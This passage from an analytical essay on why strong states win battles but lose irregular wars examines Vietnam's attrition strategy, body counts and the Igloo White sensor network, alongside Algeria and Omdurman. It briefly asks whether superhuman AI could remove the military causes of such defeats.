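# Battlefield Superiority and Political Victory in Irregular Wars: Vietnam, Iraq, Afghanistan and the Question of Superhuman AI

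## What it means to win the battles and lose the war

Strong states sometimes win nearly all the fighting against a weaker opponent and still fail to get what they went to war for. The usual first example is the Vietnam War, in which the United States tried to keep a non-communist government in power in South Vietnam. France had already had a similar experience in Algeria, and the United States later had another in Afghanistan.

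Summers, then a colonel at the US Army War College, concluded in *On Strategy* that the Army had succeeded in everything it set out to do in logistics and tactics in Vietnam. At the height of the war it moved almost a million soldiers a year in and out of the country. It repeatedly threw back the Viet Cong (the communist guerrillas of the South) and the North Vietnamese Army, inflicting terrible losses. "Everything" is a little strong, since American units lost some fights, but there is little doubt about the general pattern. On 30 April 1975, two years after the last American troops had left, North Vietnamese tanks broke through the gates of the presidential palace in Saigon, and the government the Americans had fought for surrendered.

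Summers opens his book with a conversation in Hanoi five days before that. An American colonel tells a North Vietnamese colonel that the North Vietnamese never beat the Americans on the battlefield. The other man answers that this may be so, but it is also irrelevant. His reply summarizes the problem well, whether or not the exchange took place. Clemis (2025) leaves that question open in *The Enduring Lessons of Vietnam*. Summers's own note gives the date, names the Vietnamese officer as Colonel Tu and identifies the American as Summers himself, so the story rests on his word.

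### The basic terms

Battlefield superiority is the ability to win most direct engagements and destroy enemy forces at a favourable rate. A political aim is the outcome a government goes to war to achieve. In Vietnam, the American aim was a friendly government in Saigon that could survive without American troops. South Vietnam therefore had a client government, a local one that an intervening power supports and hopes to leave in charge.

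An asymmetric war is one between sides with very unequal material power, whether or not the weaker side is a state. Arreguin-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* measures each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. It then halves the strong side's figure, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and counts the war as asymmetric only if the result is still at least five times the weak side's figure. "Strong" is relative to a particular opponent, so Italy in 1935 was strong compared with Ethiopia but weak compared with the Soviet Union. By this measure, strong sides have won more than twice as many asymmetric wars as weak sides since the early nineteenth century, which is why their defeats need explaining.

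An irregular war is one in which at least one side avoids open battle and competes for control of, or support from, a population. Many asymmetric wars are not irregular, because the weaker side fights in open battle. Official American definitions of irregular warfare have changed over time. The Irregular Warfare Center's *What is Irregular Warfare?* compares several, including one from 2020 that describes a struggle to influence populations and affect legitimacy. The Pentagon's current definition refers to states and other groups assuring or coercing one another through "indirect, non-attributable, or asymmetric activities". INSS's *Irregular Warfare Part One*, from the US National Defense University, reports the objection that asymmetry occurs in both regular and irregular war, so it does not distinguish them well. The 2020 definition is more useful for wars like Vietnam because it focuses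 on the population.

Most irregular wars in which great powers have failed were insurgencies. An insurgency is an organised armed campaign against a government or occupier, and counterinsurgency is the effort to defeat it. Both sides usually want legitimacy, the belief among a population that a government or force has the right to rule or act. People who think a government has the right to rule will pay its taxes and report its enemies without being forced to, so a government that lacks legitimacy needs many soldiers to enforce its rule.

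### What counts as winning

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* was published in 1832, after his death, is the standard reference for judging wars by their purpose. He saw war as a continuation of politics with other means added. In his view, destroying an army is a means to something else, and the ends of strategy are the objectives that finally lead to peace. A campaign that kills many enemies but brings that peace no closer has failed by this standard, however well the soldiers fought.

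Summers used Clausewitz to explain what went wrong in Vietnam. *On War* separates preparing for war (raising, equipping and supplying forces) from war proper, which is using those forces for the war's purposes. Summers thought the Army had confused the two. Civilian political scientists had explained why the country should fight, and systems analysts had worked out what means to buy, but hardly anyone had asked how those means would produce the political result. An army that defined its job as logistics and management could therefore truthfully report success while the country lost the war.

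*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) describes a prevalent belief among soldiers that answers Clausewitz's point. If an army destroys its opponent's capacity to fight, it hardly matters whether the opponent still wants to. The logic is sound, but it assumes the army can reach that capacity, and an opponent who refuses open battle is trying to keep it out of reach.

Winning can mean three different things. An army can win an engagement by driving off or destroying the force in front of it. It can control territory, so that its side governs and moves about there without repeatedly having to fight for it. And its government can reach a lasting settlement, one that the other side and the population accept, or at least stop fighting over, once most of the foreign troops have gone. Each can happen without the next. The United States even got a signed peace agreement in 1973, but the two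 Vietnamese sides kept fighting, and Saigon fell two years later.

### When superiority was enough

In the colonial wars of the late nineteenth century, soldiers had little reason to make such distinctions, because victory in battle usually led to victory in the war. The best-known example is the Battle of Omdurman, fought in Sudan on 2 September 1898. About 25,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers under Herbert Kitchener faced between 35,000 and 50,000 men from the army of the Mahdist state, an Islamic state that had taken Khartoum from the Egyptians and British in 1885.

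The Mahdist ruler, the Khalifa, began by sending some 15,000 men against Kitchener's line. Churchill, who was there as a young cavalry officer, records in *The River War* that the charge stopped about 800 yards short of the British division. It got to within 300 yards of the Sudanese battalions, who had an older rifle. Within five hours the Mahdist army had fallen apart, leaving more than 9,000 dead by Churchill's figure and about 12,000 by later ones. Kitchener lost roughly 50 men. The Khalifa rode back into his capital and ordered the great war drum beaten, but his men ignored it. The battle also won the territory and a settlement of sorts: British-led troops killed the Khalifa the following year, and Anglo-Egyptian rule in Sudan lasted until 1956.

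The political result depended on the Khalifa choosing to fight in the open, and then on his surviving soldiers choosing to stop. In Churchill's account, Kitchener hurried to occupy the city before the Mahdist army could get back to it, because his generals were happy to fight any number of men on the open plain, but "among the houses it was different." At least 20,000 of the enemy escaped, and a force that size could have kept a guerrilla war going for years. No long guerrilla war followed, and Churchill's explanation is that the men had had enough.

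Mack, writing as the Vietnam War was ending, generalizes the first of those points. He draws on Mao Zedong, who had noted that local forces with inferior weapons always lose when they fight a modern army on that army's terms. Mack adds that such colonial wars met little opposition at home because quick success made them popular. His two exceptions are the Boer War and the Irish rebellion of 1916 to 1922, where resistance was long and bitter and real opposition to the war grew in Britain.

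### Indochina and Algeria

After 1945, military superiority no longer reliably brought victory in colonial wars. Mack's starkest example is French Indochina, the colony that included Vietnam. France held it for more than sixty years with a locally based army of only about 15,000 men. In 1946 the Viet Minh, a communist-led nationalist movement, began a guerrilla war. By 1954 France had an expeditionary force of nearly 200,000 there, about thirteen times the old garrison and far better armed, but it conceded defeat.

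The comparison shows that the force needed to hold a country depends greatly on how many of its people are organised to resist, and that number can change within a few years even as weapons improve. A garrison of 15,000 does not prove that the Vietnamese had ever thought French rule legitimate, because people also keep quiet when resistance looks hopeless.

Indochina is not a clear example of winning the battles, however. The Viet Minh had Chinese arms by the end, and in 1954 they destroyed a French force in a set-piece battle at Dien Bien Phu. Mack argues that the direct military damage was small, since only 3 per cent of the French forces in Indochina were there. France could have raised more troops, and the United States was already paying for most of the war, but the defeat left the French government politically unable to send more men.

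Algeria is the clearer case. It had a large European settler population, and French law treated it as part of France. When the National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt on 1 November 1954, the French command was confident, with some reason. Médard notes in *The military aspects of the Algerian War*, a history on a French government site, that France had outlasted more than twenty revolts there since 1830. The army in Algeria had no more than 50,000 men when the FLN revolt began, fewer than 15,000 of them fit for operations, but it grew to 460,000 by August 1956.

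In January 1957, with bombs going off in Algiers, the government gave the army police powers there. The Battle of Algiers lasted until September, and the paratroopers won it outright. They dismantled the bombing networks, largely by torturing suspects for information. More than 2,000 suspects disappeared. Mack thinks these methods also did much to provoke opposition in France to the war.

The French then did well in the countryside too. They built electrified and mined fences along the Moroccan and Tunisian borders, and in 1957 the rebels lost more weapons than they captured or brought in. When the FLN tried to break through the fences in early 1958, it lost 4,000 men and France lost 1,000. A rolling offensive under General Maurice Challe, from February 1959 to March 1960, killed or captured nearly 48,000 fighters and cut the number left inside Algeria to around 22,000. Médard puts the war's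 total dead at about 153,000 on the rebel side and 25,000 on the French side. The ratio is roughly eight to one after excluding rebel deaths from internal purges and clashes with Moroccan and Tunisian forces, and French deaths from accident and illness.

Algeria became independent on 5 July 1962, less than five years after the paratroopers' victory in Algiers. The rebel army had long since given up on liberating the country by force. Most of its remaining troops, around 30,000 men, were across the borders in Tunisia and Morocco, waiting for a negotiated settlement. The war had brought down the French political system and returned Charles de Gaulle to power in 1958, and in 1961 part of the army attempted a coup against him. A few days after the Algerian revolt began, the interior minister, François Mitterrand, had said that the only negotiation was war. De Gaulle eventually granted everything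 the rebels had first asked for and more, and most of the French public backed him.

### Military and political sources of failure

The causes at work in these wars fall into two groups. The first is military. Insurgents are hard for an army to find because they live among civilians and look like them, which is known as the identification problem. Fighting also takes lives, money and time, and an opponent with no hope of winning a battle can still add to these losses.

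The political and social causes of defeat would remain even if the fighting went perfectly. Insurgents usually have more at stake because they have nowhere else to go, while the foreign power can always go home (Mack built his theory on this inequality). The population may not consent to the proposed government, whoever is winning. The client government may be too weak or too distrusted to survive on its own. The aim may also be one that force cannot achieve, such as making the inhabitants of a captured city regard the new government as theirs.

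By 1960 France had made great progress in finding and destroying Algerian fighters, but it later left Algeria anyway. This is decent evidence that political causes can be enough to lose a war. It is weaker evidence that military causes don't matter, because France's military success still required a lot of money and many conscripts.

Some causes belong in both groups, most obviously casualties among the strong side's own soldiers. The fighting determines how many die, but the public's tolerance for those deaths depends on what it thinks the war is for. Mack holds that French opinion turned mainly because of the war's toll on the French, and much less because of its toll on Algerians. If he is right, the war might have gone on much longer had it taken a much smaller toll on the French. The interrogations in Algiers also belong in both groups, because they solved the identification problem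 but reduced political support in France.

People who agree on the facts still disagree about why the United States lost in Vietnam. Summers thought the Army had worn itself out fighting guerrillas, who were a secondary force. On his view, the defeat was largely due to bad military strategy, and better strategists might have avoided it. Clemis blames the habit of putting military strength ahead of politics and diplomacy, which implies that a better-fought war of the same kind would probably have ended the same way.

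Superhuman AI means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning, intelligence analysis and persuasion. Which of these causes of defeat could it remove? If it removed only the military ones, would the states that had it achieve what they fought for, or would they win their battles by a wider margin and still withdraw without achieving it?

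## Vietnam, 1965–1975: the plan to kill fighters faster than they were replaced

In 1964 the Johnson administration put in writing that it wanted, in the words of *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam*, "an independent non-Communist South Vietnam", which did not have to host a Western base or join a Western alliance. It wanted the communist government in Hanoi to leave the South alone, but did not set out to overthrow it. It also wanted the South Vietnamese government in Saigon to manage without large American forces. By early 1965 the Saigon government was close to losing, and President Lyndon Johnson began sending combat troops.

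General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in South Vietnam from 1964 to 1968, relied heavily on attrition, destroying an opponent's forces faster than he can replace them. Moïse points out in *The War in Numbers* that Washington never let the military launch a large ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos, so it placed much of its hope in killing communist soldiers inside the South. If the communist forces shrank far enough, Hanoi would see that it could not win and might give up.

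The second of those steps seemed reasonable in 1965. Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, reconstructs American officials' hopes. Insurgents in Greece, the Philippines and Malaya had faded away after enough defeats, and the communist side in Korea had settled for roughly the old border after a stalemate with heavy losses. The Soviet Union might also press Hanoi, which it supplied, to compromise. North Vietnam could stop at any time and keep its own state, a choice Germany and Japan did not have in 1945. At the end of 1965 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave the plan an even chance of success by early 1967.

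In February 1966, at a conference in Honolulu, Johnson's officials gave Westmoreland six goals for the year. The last was to "attrite" communist forces at least as fast as they could put men in the field. The point at which losses overtake replacements is called the crossover point. *Planning for a War in Paradise* (Daddis, 2019) objects that critics have focused too narrowly on this goal. The others included raising the share of the population living in secure areas from 50 to 60 per cent and opening half of the critical roads and railways. Westmoreland also repeatedly told his commanders that the fighting was meant to let the Saigon government return to the countryside.

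The documents support Daddis, but most of the money went to the fighting. In June 1966 Johnson's aide Robert Komer estimated that the United States was spending about twenty times as much on the military side of the war as on the civil side, and that it had sent 300,000 troops and 3,000 civilians.

American forces in South Vietnam kept growing until April 1969, when they peaked at 543,000, nearly five times the size of the Soviet force that later fought in Afghanistan. According to Moïse's tables, American fighter-bombers and B-52 heavy bombers used about 6.7 million tons of munitions on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia between 1964 and 1973. In the Second World War, the United States and Britain dropped about 2.8 million tons in Europe and the United States dropped another 0.6 million in the Pacific, about half as much in total. Nearly half of the Indochina tonnage fell on South Vietnam, the country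 the United States was defending.

### The recruitment balance

A simple sum shows what attrition has to achieve. Let *r* be the number of fighters an insurgency recruits in an ordinary year. Let *k* be the number its enemies remove by killing them, capturing them or persuading them to defect. Let *b* be the number of new recruits that each removal provokes, such as a dead man's brothers, or people whose relatives died in the same air strike. Then:

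yearly change in insurgent strength = *r* + *bk* − *k*

These numbers are illustrative and do not describe Vietnam. Suppose *r* is 20,000 and *k* is 50,000. If *b* is 0.5, the violence provokes 25,000 new recruits and the insurgency shrinks by 5,000. If *b* is 0.7, it provokes 35,000 and the insurgency grows by 5,000. The army's reports of enemy losses would look identical in both cases, because it removed the same number of fighters.

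Rearranging the sum gives the crossover point. The insurgency shrinks only if *k* is greater than *r* divided by (1 − *b*).

| Recruits provoked per fighter removed (*b*) | Yearly change if *r* = 20,000 and *k* = 50,000 | Removals needed to reach the crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | −5,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.7 | +5,000 | about 67,000 |
| 0.9 | +15,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 | +20,000 | none is enough |

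If *b* is 1 or more, no amount of killing is enough, because every removal brings in at least one replacement. An army could eventually run out of people to provoke, but only by destroying the population it is supposed to be winning over. *b* depends on how the army fights. A raid that captures one organiser and a barrage that kills him along with his neighbours both add one to *k*, but they probably affect recruitment very differently.

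None of the main American statistics tracked *b*. Moïse mentions areas that nearly everyone had fled, mostly to escape American and South Vietnamese bombing and shelling. The Viet Cong could not recruit in an empty district, so the bombing may have lowered *r* there while raising *b* among the refugees. The surviving figures do not show which effect was larger.

### Why the Americans never secured the balance

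In Vietnam the communists decided much of *k*, which the sum treats as the stronger army's decision. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints papers that the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office circulated inside the government. For one of these papers, in May 1967, analysts sorted 56 firefights from the previous year by how they had developed. In 37 of them, communist troops had attacked a landing zone, assaulted an American position or ambushed a unit on the move. In another seven, the Americans had unexpectedly run into a dug-in enemy. American troops had ambushed a moving enemy unit in only five. The sample may not be typical, because it came from fights that two writers had recorded in detail, but a separate Army study of different battles found that the enemy started the fight 88 per cent of the time.

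In September 1968 the analysts tested whether the Americans and their allies held the initiative. If they did, communist deaths should have risen and fallen with the number of allied operations. Over thirty months, communist deaths instead followed the number of communist attacks, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. American deaths also followed communist attacks, with a correlation of 0.93. The number of large allied operations had little relation to either death toll, but the number of days allied battalions spent in the field was moderately correlated with both. The analysts concluded that if the communists could control their own losses, a strategy of attrition was untenable. They thought the communists could sustain the loss rates of early 1968 for at least three more years.

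The Army staff called the comparison unfair because it counted a large American operation once, even if the operation led to a dozen fights, but counted every communist attack separately. The staff also argued that a side did not have the initiative if it used its freedom mainly to avoid battle. The first criticism is a good one. Another problem is that the thirty months include the Tet offensive of early 1968, when attacks and deaths jumped together. A few extreme months like these can produce a high correlation by themselves.

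The Army's second criticism matters less, because an opponent trying to outlast the Americans only has to keep *k* at a level he can bear, not dominate the battlefield. He can do that by hiding in the jungle for a while. In July 1968, communist deaths fell sharply although allied operations continued at a very high level.

Hanoi also had much control over *r*, because it could send its own soldiers to fight in the South. By Daddis's figure, about 50,000 soldiers and political organisers came down the Ho Chi Minh Trail in 1965 alone. The trail ran through Laos, and according to a report Mueller cites, between 10 and 20 per cent of the men died on the march, largely from malaria. Replacements kept arriving despite some of the heaviest bombing in history and a network of electronic sensors along the route. The communists also had sanctuaries in Laos and Cambodia, where Westmoreland could not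 send his troops. *Secret 1969 War Study Shaped 1972 Strategy* quotes a Defense Department analyst who complained that during four years of intensive combat the enemy had more than doubled its combat forces and doubled the level of infiltration.

In any case, Westmoreland's headquarters had no reliable way to tell whether it had reached the crossover point. It estimated enemy losses mainly from the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported finding after a fight. A low count could hurt an officer's chances of promotion. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, recalled callers on the radio telling him to make up a number when he did not have one. In a 1974 survey of Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, 61 per cent of respondents said the count was often inflated.

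Some officers listed civilians killed in the crossfire as enemy soldiers. Each such death adds one to the reported *k* in the recruitment balance but removes nobody from the enemy's ranks, and it may well add a recruit.

The total body count may have been roughly right, because Moïse argues that the imaginary bodies about offset the real deaths that nobody could count, such as those from disease and long-range bombing. The estimates of enemy strength were worse. The official figure for communist political workers was 39,175 in January 1966 and still 39,175 in September 1967. Intelligence officers prepared much higher estimates that year, but Westmoreland blocked them because he was worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react. In October his headquarters left the militias and political workers out of its total for enemy strength, which fell from 295,840 to 235,852.

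The headquarters undercounted even regular troops. On 31 January 1968 it counted 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South, but by July it had raised its estimate for January to 93,501. With errors that large, nobody could have told whether enemy strength had risen or fallen slightly over a year.

### How much the communists would bear

A shrinking army can fight on if its leaders accept the losses. Mueller tried to work out how unusual the Vietnamese communists were in accepting theirs. The official American estimate was about 951,000 communist battle deaths from 1965 to 1974. He thought this much too high and settled on 500,000 to 600,000. In a 1969 interview, Vo Nguyen Giap, the North Vietnamese commander, agreed that he had lost half a million men.

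To compare the battle deaths with those in other wars, Mueller divided them by a population of 20 million: the 16 million people in the North plus a rough allowance for communist supporters in the South. He found that 2.5 to 3 per cent of this population had died in battle. Hardly any participant in a catalogue of 100 international wars since 1816 had lost even 2 per cent. Germany and the Soviet Union, both fighting for survival, each lost about 4.4 per cent in the Second World War, while Japan surrendered after losing 1.4 per cent.

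Dividing by all 30 million or so Vietnamese, rather than Mueller's 20 million, lowers his figure to 2 per cent or a little less, which is still very high. But he may also have underestimated the deaths. Hanoi later said it had lost 1.1 million dead and another 300,000 missing. Moïse thinks these are only rough estimates, though not obviously inconsistent with the American figures. If they are roughly right, the dead alone come to more than 5 per cent of Mueller's 20 million.

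Mueller concludes that American officials made a reasonable mistake, since nearly every other country would have stopped fighting much sooner. He could not say where Hanoi's breaking point lay. It might have been only a little above the losses Hanoi actually suffered, at 4 or 5 per cent of the population, or close to extermination.

In a comment published with Mueller's article, Richard Betts thought Mueller had underrated how much Hanoi's goal mattered to it. The North regarded the South as part of its own country and wanted it back, so its interest in winning may not have declined much as its losses grew. Mueller answered that Hanoi could always have retreated to the North and tried again later, as it had done after 1954. They agreed that Hanoi would accept heavier losses than Washington had expected.

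The communists were also wearing down the Americans. In a 1966 memorandum that appears in *Key Texts From Pentagon's Vietnam Study*, McNamara warned Johnson that the enemy had adopted "a strategy of attriting our national will". Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, had reportedly predicted that the Americans would kill ten of his soldiers for each one they lost, and would still tire first. Moïse estimates that the ratio of communist to American deaths was closer to twenty to one, although it was much lower if South Vietnamese soldiers' deaths are added to the American total.

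### Tet and the American withdrawal

At the end of January 1968, during the Tet lunar new year holiday, the communists stopped avoiding battle and tried to win quickly. They attacked 34 provincial towns, 64 district towns and all of the autonomous cities, according to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 c*, a volume of the Defense Department's secret history of the war. They hoped that the South Vietnamese army would collapse and the population would rise up, but neither happened. About 30,000 of the attackers died, and the Viet Cong lost so many fighters and organisers that North Vietnamese regulars had to do nearly all the large-scale fighting from then on. For part of 1968 the Americans probably passed the crossover point, at least against the southern guerrillas.

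American losses were severe too, averaging 403 combat deaths a week from 29 January to 22 June. Westmoreland's headquarters had made the shock worse by understating enemy strength just as North Vietnamese troops were moving south in large numbers. Moïse thinks that if the headquarters had acknowledged the build-up, officials might have taken warnings of an offensive more seriously.

In late February General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked Johnson to raise the force in Vietnam from 506,000 to about 732,000, which would have meant a large call-up of reservists. Johnson agreed to only about 537,000. On 31 March he announced that he would not run for re-election and that he was substantially reducing hostilities. But the bombing of Indochina rose by more than 15,000 tons the next month, the largest monthly increase of his presidency. Washington authorised no further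 troop increases, however. The official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff treats Tet as a costly tactical defeat for the attackers that nevertheless set Washington on the way to de-escalation.

Richard Nixon, who became president in January 1969, began withdrawing American troops and handing the ground war to the South Vietnamese army, a policy known as Vietnamization. American troop numbers fell from 475,200 at the end of 1969 to 24,200 at the end of 1972. In the spring of 1972, North Vietnam invaded with 14 divisions and 200 tanks. South Vietnamese troops and American bombers stopped the offensive, and estimates of communist deaths range from 50,000 to nearly 100,000.

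The peace agreement of January 1973 left North Vietnamese divisions inside the South. Nixon had secretly promised South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, that the United States would retaliate if Hanoi broke the agreement, but Congress then prohibited American military operations in Indochina and, in 1974, cut aid to Saigon. When the North attacked again in 1975, Thieu's government attempted a large retreat to a shorter defensive line. The retreat became a rout, and Saigon fell that April.

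### Summers and the conventional invasion

Summers, who regarded the guerrillas as a secondary force, emphasised that North Vietnam's regular army took Saigon. He thought the US Army should have sealed off the South by holding a line across the demilitarised zone and Laos, and left the guerrillas to the South Vietnamese. If he is right, Vietnam is a poor example of a strong state losing to an insurgency.

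Summers is right about 1975, and largely right about the fighting after Tet. But his account also needs to explain why American troops had left before the final invasion, after years of mostly inconclusive fighting against opponents who usually chose when to fight. *The Intelligence Community's Struggle to Paint a Clear Picture in Vietnam* contrasts Summers with a rival camp that includes the military analyst Andrew Krepinevich. That camp thought the insurgency in the South was central to the war, and that the North was exploiting grievances that would have needed attention in any case. On this view, a barrier in Laos would have left the main problem unsolved.

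It is also unclear how much a bigger conventional war would have helped. Mueller considers the boldest version, an invasion of North Vietnam, which might have brought in China or the Soviet Union. Even if it had not, he thinks, the Americans could have ended up fighting a guerrilla war throughout Indochina, much like the one the French had lost.

Saigon could not stop the invasion, even though on paper it had more than a million men under arms at the end of 1972. The true number was smaller because commanders kept nonexistent soldiers on their rosters and pocketed the pay. American estimates of these "ghosts" ranged from 10 to 20 per cent of the total. The army was still large, and the Americans had modelled it on their own conventional forces. If the decisive threat was conventional, as Summers believed, much of the failure lies with the client government and with an army that could not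 fight well without American firepower and supplies.

### Sorley and the years after 1968

The historian Lewis Sorley argues in *A Better War* (1999) that the Americans did find a strategy that worked. In his account, General Creighton Abrams, who succeeded Westmoreland in 1968, turned from large search operations to protecting the population. Sorley thinks the war was won by late 1970 and remained so until Congress cut off the support South Vietnam had been counting on.

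A good deal of evidence supports this. By the start of 1970, American officials rated four-fifths of South Vietnam's hamlets as under at least reasonable government control. Betts, who is not an enthusiast for the war, thought it only a slight exaggeration to say that the United States and Saigon won the counterinsurgency between Tet and the 1973 agreement. Many South Vietnamese had turned against the Viet Cong after the brutality of Tet. After the aid cuts, the South Vietnamese army did run short of ammunition and spare parts.

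Betts nevertheless calls this a hollow victory, because Saigon did not fill the gap that the Viet Cong had left. Fewer than 4 per cent of hamlets were in the top category, where the government had all but eliminated the Viet Cong and was providing decent services. Officials had chosen to establish thin control over as many places as possible before strengthening it anywhere. Hanoi was saving its strength while the Americans went home. More than 20,000 South Vietnamese troops were still dying in the war each year from 1969 to 1971, so it is hard to argue that it had been won.

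American officials had doubted from the start that Saigon could manage alone. *Secret Viet Study for Nixon Stirs Furor* describes a review that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, compiled in early 1969. All the agencies agreed that South Vietnam's forces, even when fully modernised, could not fight both the Viet Cong and a sizable North Vietnamese force successfully without American air power, artillery, logistics and some ground troops. The 1972 offensive supports their judgement. Saigon's army held, but American aircraft used more than 550,000 tons of munitions in South Vietnam that year, and nearly 40,000 South Vietnamese troops died.

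Sorley's defenders could reply that American support did not have to end. The United States has kept troops in South Korea since the Korean War, and few people count that as a defeat. The 1964 statement of aims had explicitly allowed South Vietnam to accept outside military help. With steady aid and American bombers on call, Saigon might have lasted much longer, possibly for good, but it is uncertain how long Americans would have kept providing them. Betts thinks Congress cut the aid because it had seen too many years of carnage and wasted effort on behalf of an inept client. If he is right, the cut was largely a result of how the war had gone, and a plan that depended on Congress never losing patience was already in trouble by 1968.

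## Vietnam's sensors, computers and hamlet scores

The Americans in Vietnam had trouble seeing the soldiers and supplies that came down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, mostly under jungle, and knowing which side controlled each of the South's hamlets. McNamara's Pentagon tried to solve both problems with computers. The Air Force built Igloo White, a network of electronic sensors in Laos, to watch the trail. American and South Vietnamese officials filled in questionnaires about the hamlets, and a computer turned their answers into scores.

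### From a microphone in a tree to an air strike

In 1966 a group of university scientists known as the Jasons told McNamara that bombing North Vietnam had done nothing measurable to stop Hanoi from supporting the war in the South. According to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), the official Air Force history, they proposed instead using sensors to detect movement on the trail and aircraft to attack whatever the sensors found. They thought this might cost $800 million, not counting the aircraft, and warned that the enemy could trick the sensors, bring in anti-aircraft guns and find new routes.

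Westmoreland and other senior commanders disliked the idea, but by the time the scientists reported, McNamara had already decided to try it. He also wanted a line of strongpoints and minefields along the northern edge of South Vietnam. North Vietnamese artillery disrupted the construction, and the line never grew beyond four large bases. The electronic part began operating in Laos in late 1967.

Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings of five or six along roads the Air Force had already found. Acoustic sensors came down by parachute, caught in the trees and picked up sounds. Seismic sensors buried themselves in the ground, leaving only an antenna that looked like a plant visible, and detected the vibrations of passing trucks. Their batteries ran down after a few weeks, and aircraft had to drop more.

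The sensors' signals were too weak to reach the base, so relay aircraft circled overhead day and night. At first these were converted airliners with crews of 17 or 18. The Air Force hoped to replace them with small unmanned planes, but the small planes' engines kept failing, and they never flew an operational mission without a pilot.

The relay aircraft passed the signals to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. About 400 Air Force people worked there with two IBM 360-65 computers, the most powerful then available according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). The computers stored a map of the trail and the position of every sensor. As a convoy set off one sensor after another, analysts could work out its speed and direction and estimate where it would be next. If the target seemed worthwhile, they alerted a controller in a flying command post, who called in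 a strike. Aircraft sometimes arrived within five minutes. Since nobody at the centre had seen the trucks, the aircraft attacked the whole stretch of road where the trucks were expected to be.

An Air Force officer boasted in 1971: "We wire the Ho Chi Minh Trail like a drugstore pinball machine". Aircraft dropped more than 20,000 sensors on Laos, and 80 per cent of them worked after landing, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*. The most common seismic model cost only $619 in 1972. The whole system was far more expensive. Nalty puts the initial investment at slightly over $2 billion, including laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft, and the running costs at about $200 million a year. (Elsewhere in the same book he says that operating it cost at least another $2 billion in total, which is hard to square with the yearly figure.)

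### Counting trucks

The Air Force judged the campaign largely by the number of trucks it hit. It claimed to have destroyed or damaged 6,000 in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in 1969–70 and about 20,000 in 1970–71. Its claims over four dry seasons totaled 46,000. Gunships, slow aircraft with heavy guns and night-vision equipment, accounted for more than half of the trucks claimed in 1970–71 and mostly found their targets without the sensors.

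Many officials did not believe the numbers. General William Momyer, who had commanded the Seventh Air Force, the headquarters that ran the air war from Saigon, later said the claims were sometimes double the enemy's stock of trucks. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency cut the claimed figures by 75 per cent.

During the 1969–70 dry season, reconnaissance jets flew at dawn to photograph the trucks that crews had reported hitting overnight. In the first six weeks, they confirmed 7 of 103. The Air Force did not lower its totals. It had some justification, because crews often reported the wrong coordinates and the North Vietnamese dragged wrecks into the jungle, but the same reasons could have been used to defend almost any claim, however exaggerated.

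Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the Air Force historian Eduard Mark, who partly defended the claims, finding that they roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam was importing. But Hanoi ordered many more trucks in 1971, and Nalty thinks it was probably preparing for the losses it expected in its 1972 invasion.

Estimates of how much cargo got through varied even more. The Seventh Air Force reported that only about 12 per cent of the supplies entering Laos in the 1970–71 dry season got through. Momyer later put the share at about a quarter. Thayer, who had run the Pentagon office that analysed the war, thought that more than two-thirds of the supplies that started down the trail reached the battlefield. George Keegan, the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, said that air power could stop perhaps 10 to 15 per cent, which would let 85 to 90 per cent through.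 The estimates did not all cover the same season, but that can hardly explain so wide a range.

The North Vietnamese adapted, partly in the ways the Jasons had predicted. They destroyed some sensors and may have played recordings of truck noise to others. Because some sensors detected people by their sweat and urine, the North Vietnamese hung buckets of urine in the trees. They cleared mines by throwing rocks or dragging branches over them. They hid roads under canopies of vines and potted plants, built bridges just below the surface of the water, and floated supplies down rivers in drums. Convoys moved after the American day patrols left in the late afternoon and before the night patrols arrived. Anti-aircraft gunners shot down more than 150 aircraft in the four dry seasons and forced others to fly too high for their instruments to work well.

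A more basic weakness was that the sensors could only cover roads the Americans knew about, and the network of roads and trails may eventually have reached 12,000 miles. The sensors were also much better at detecting trucks than men. A seismic sensor could detect footsteps from 165 feet away at best, and the soldiers mostly used paths separate from the truck roads. One defector said that his group of about 300 had travelled from southern Laos deep into Cambodia without seeing a tyre track. Until near the end of the campaign, Igloo White did little to reduce the flow of northern soldiers, who by then made up a large share of the enemy's recruits.

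### What the sensors achieved

Igloo White had some military success. It helped aircraft destroy a great many trucks, even if the claimed kills are heavily discounted, and made work on the trail dangerous for the 30,000 or more people who ran it. Some of the sensors worked very well in early 1968, when the Marines used them to defend Khe Sanh, a besieged base near the Laotian border. Momyer believed that the bombing limited the number of troops Hanoi could supply in the South. Thayer agreed that there was probably a ceiling but thought it was "pretty high", because the war in the South required few supplies. Only about a twentieth of North Vietnam's imports started down the trail.

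North Vietnam's allies replaced the trucks it lost, so it did not bear the full burden of its losses. It could also wait to attack. It launched no big offensive in the spring of 1971, which Momyer took as proof that the bombing had worked. A Pentagon review left open whether the North was short of supplies or was saving them until the Americans had gone.

The invasion of 1972 surprised the people who ran the sensors, because tanks had come all the way down the trail without setting off an alarm. General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Air Force in the Pacific, asked how the system had missed so many tanks, trucks and guns. One of his analysts, C. V. Sturdevant, replied that the sensors had covered only the known roads, and that many supplies had probably come by others. He thought that covering the rest of the network would have taken far too much money and far too many lives.

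Nalty concludes that the bombing made infiltration harder without weakening Hanoi's resolve. He thinks it could have worked only alongside heavy ground fighting in the South, which would have forced the North to use up supplies faster than it could replace them. His explanation seems right but leaves out the Saigon government's weakness in the villages.

### How 169 answers became one number

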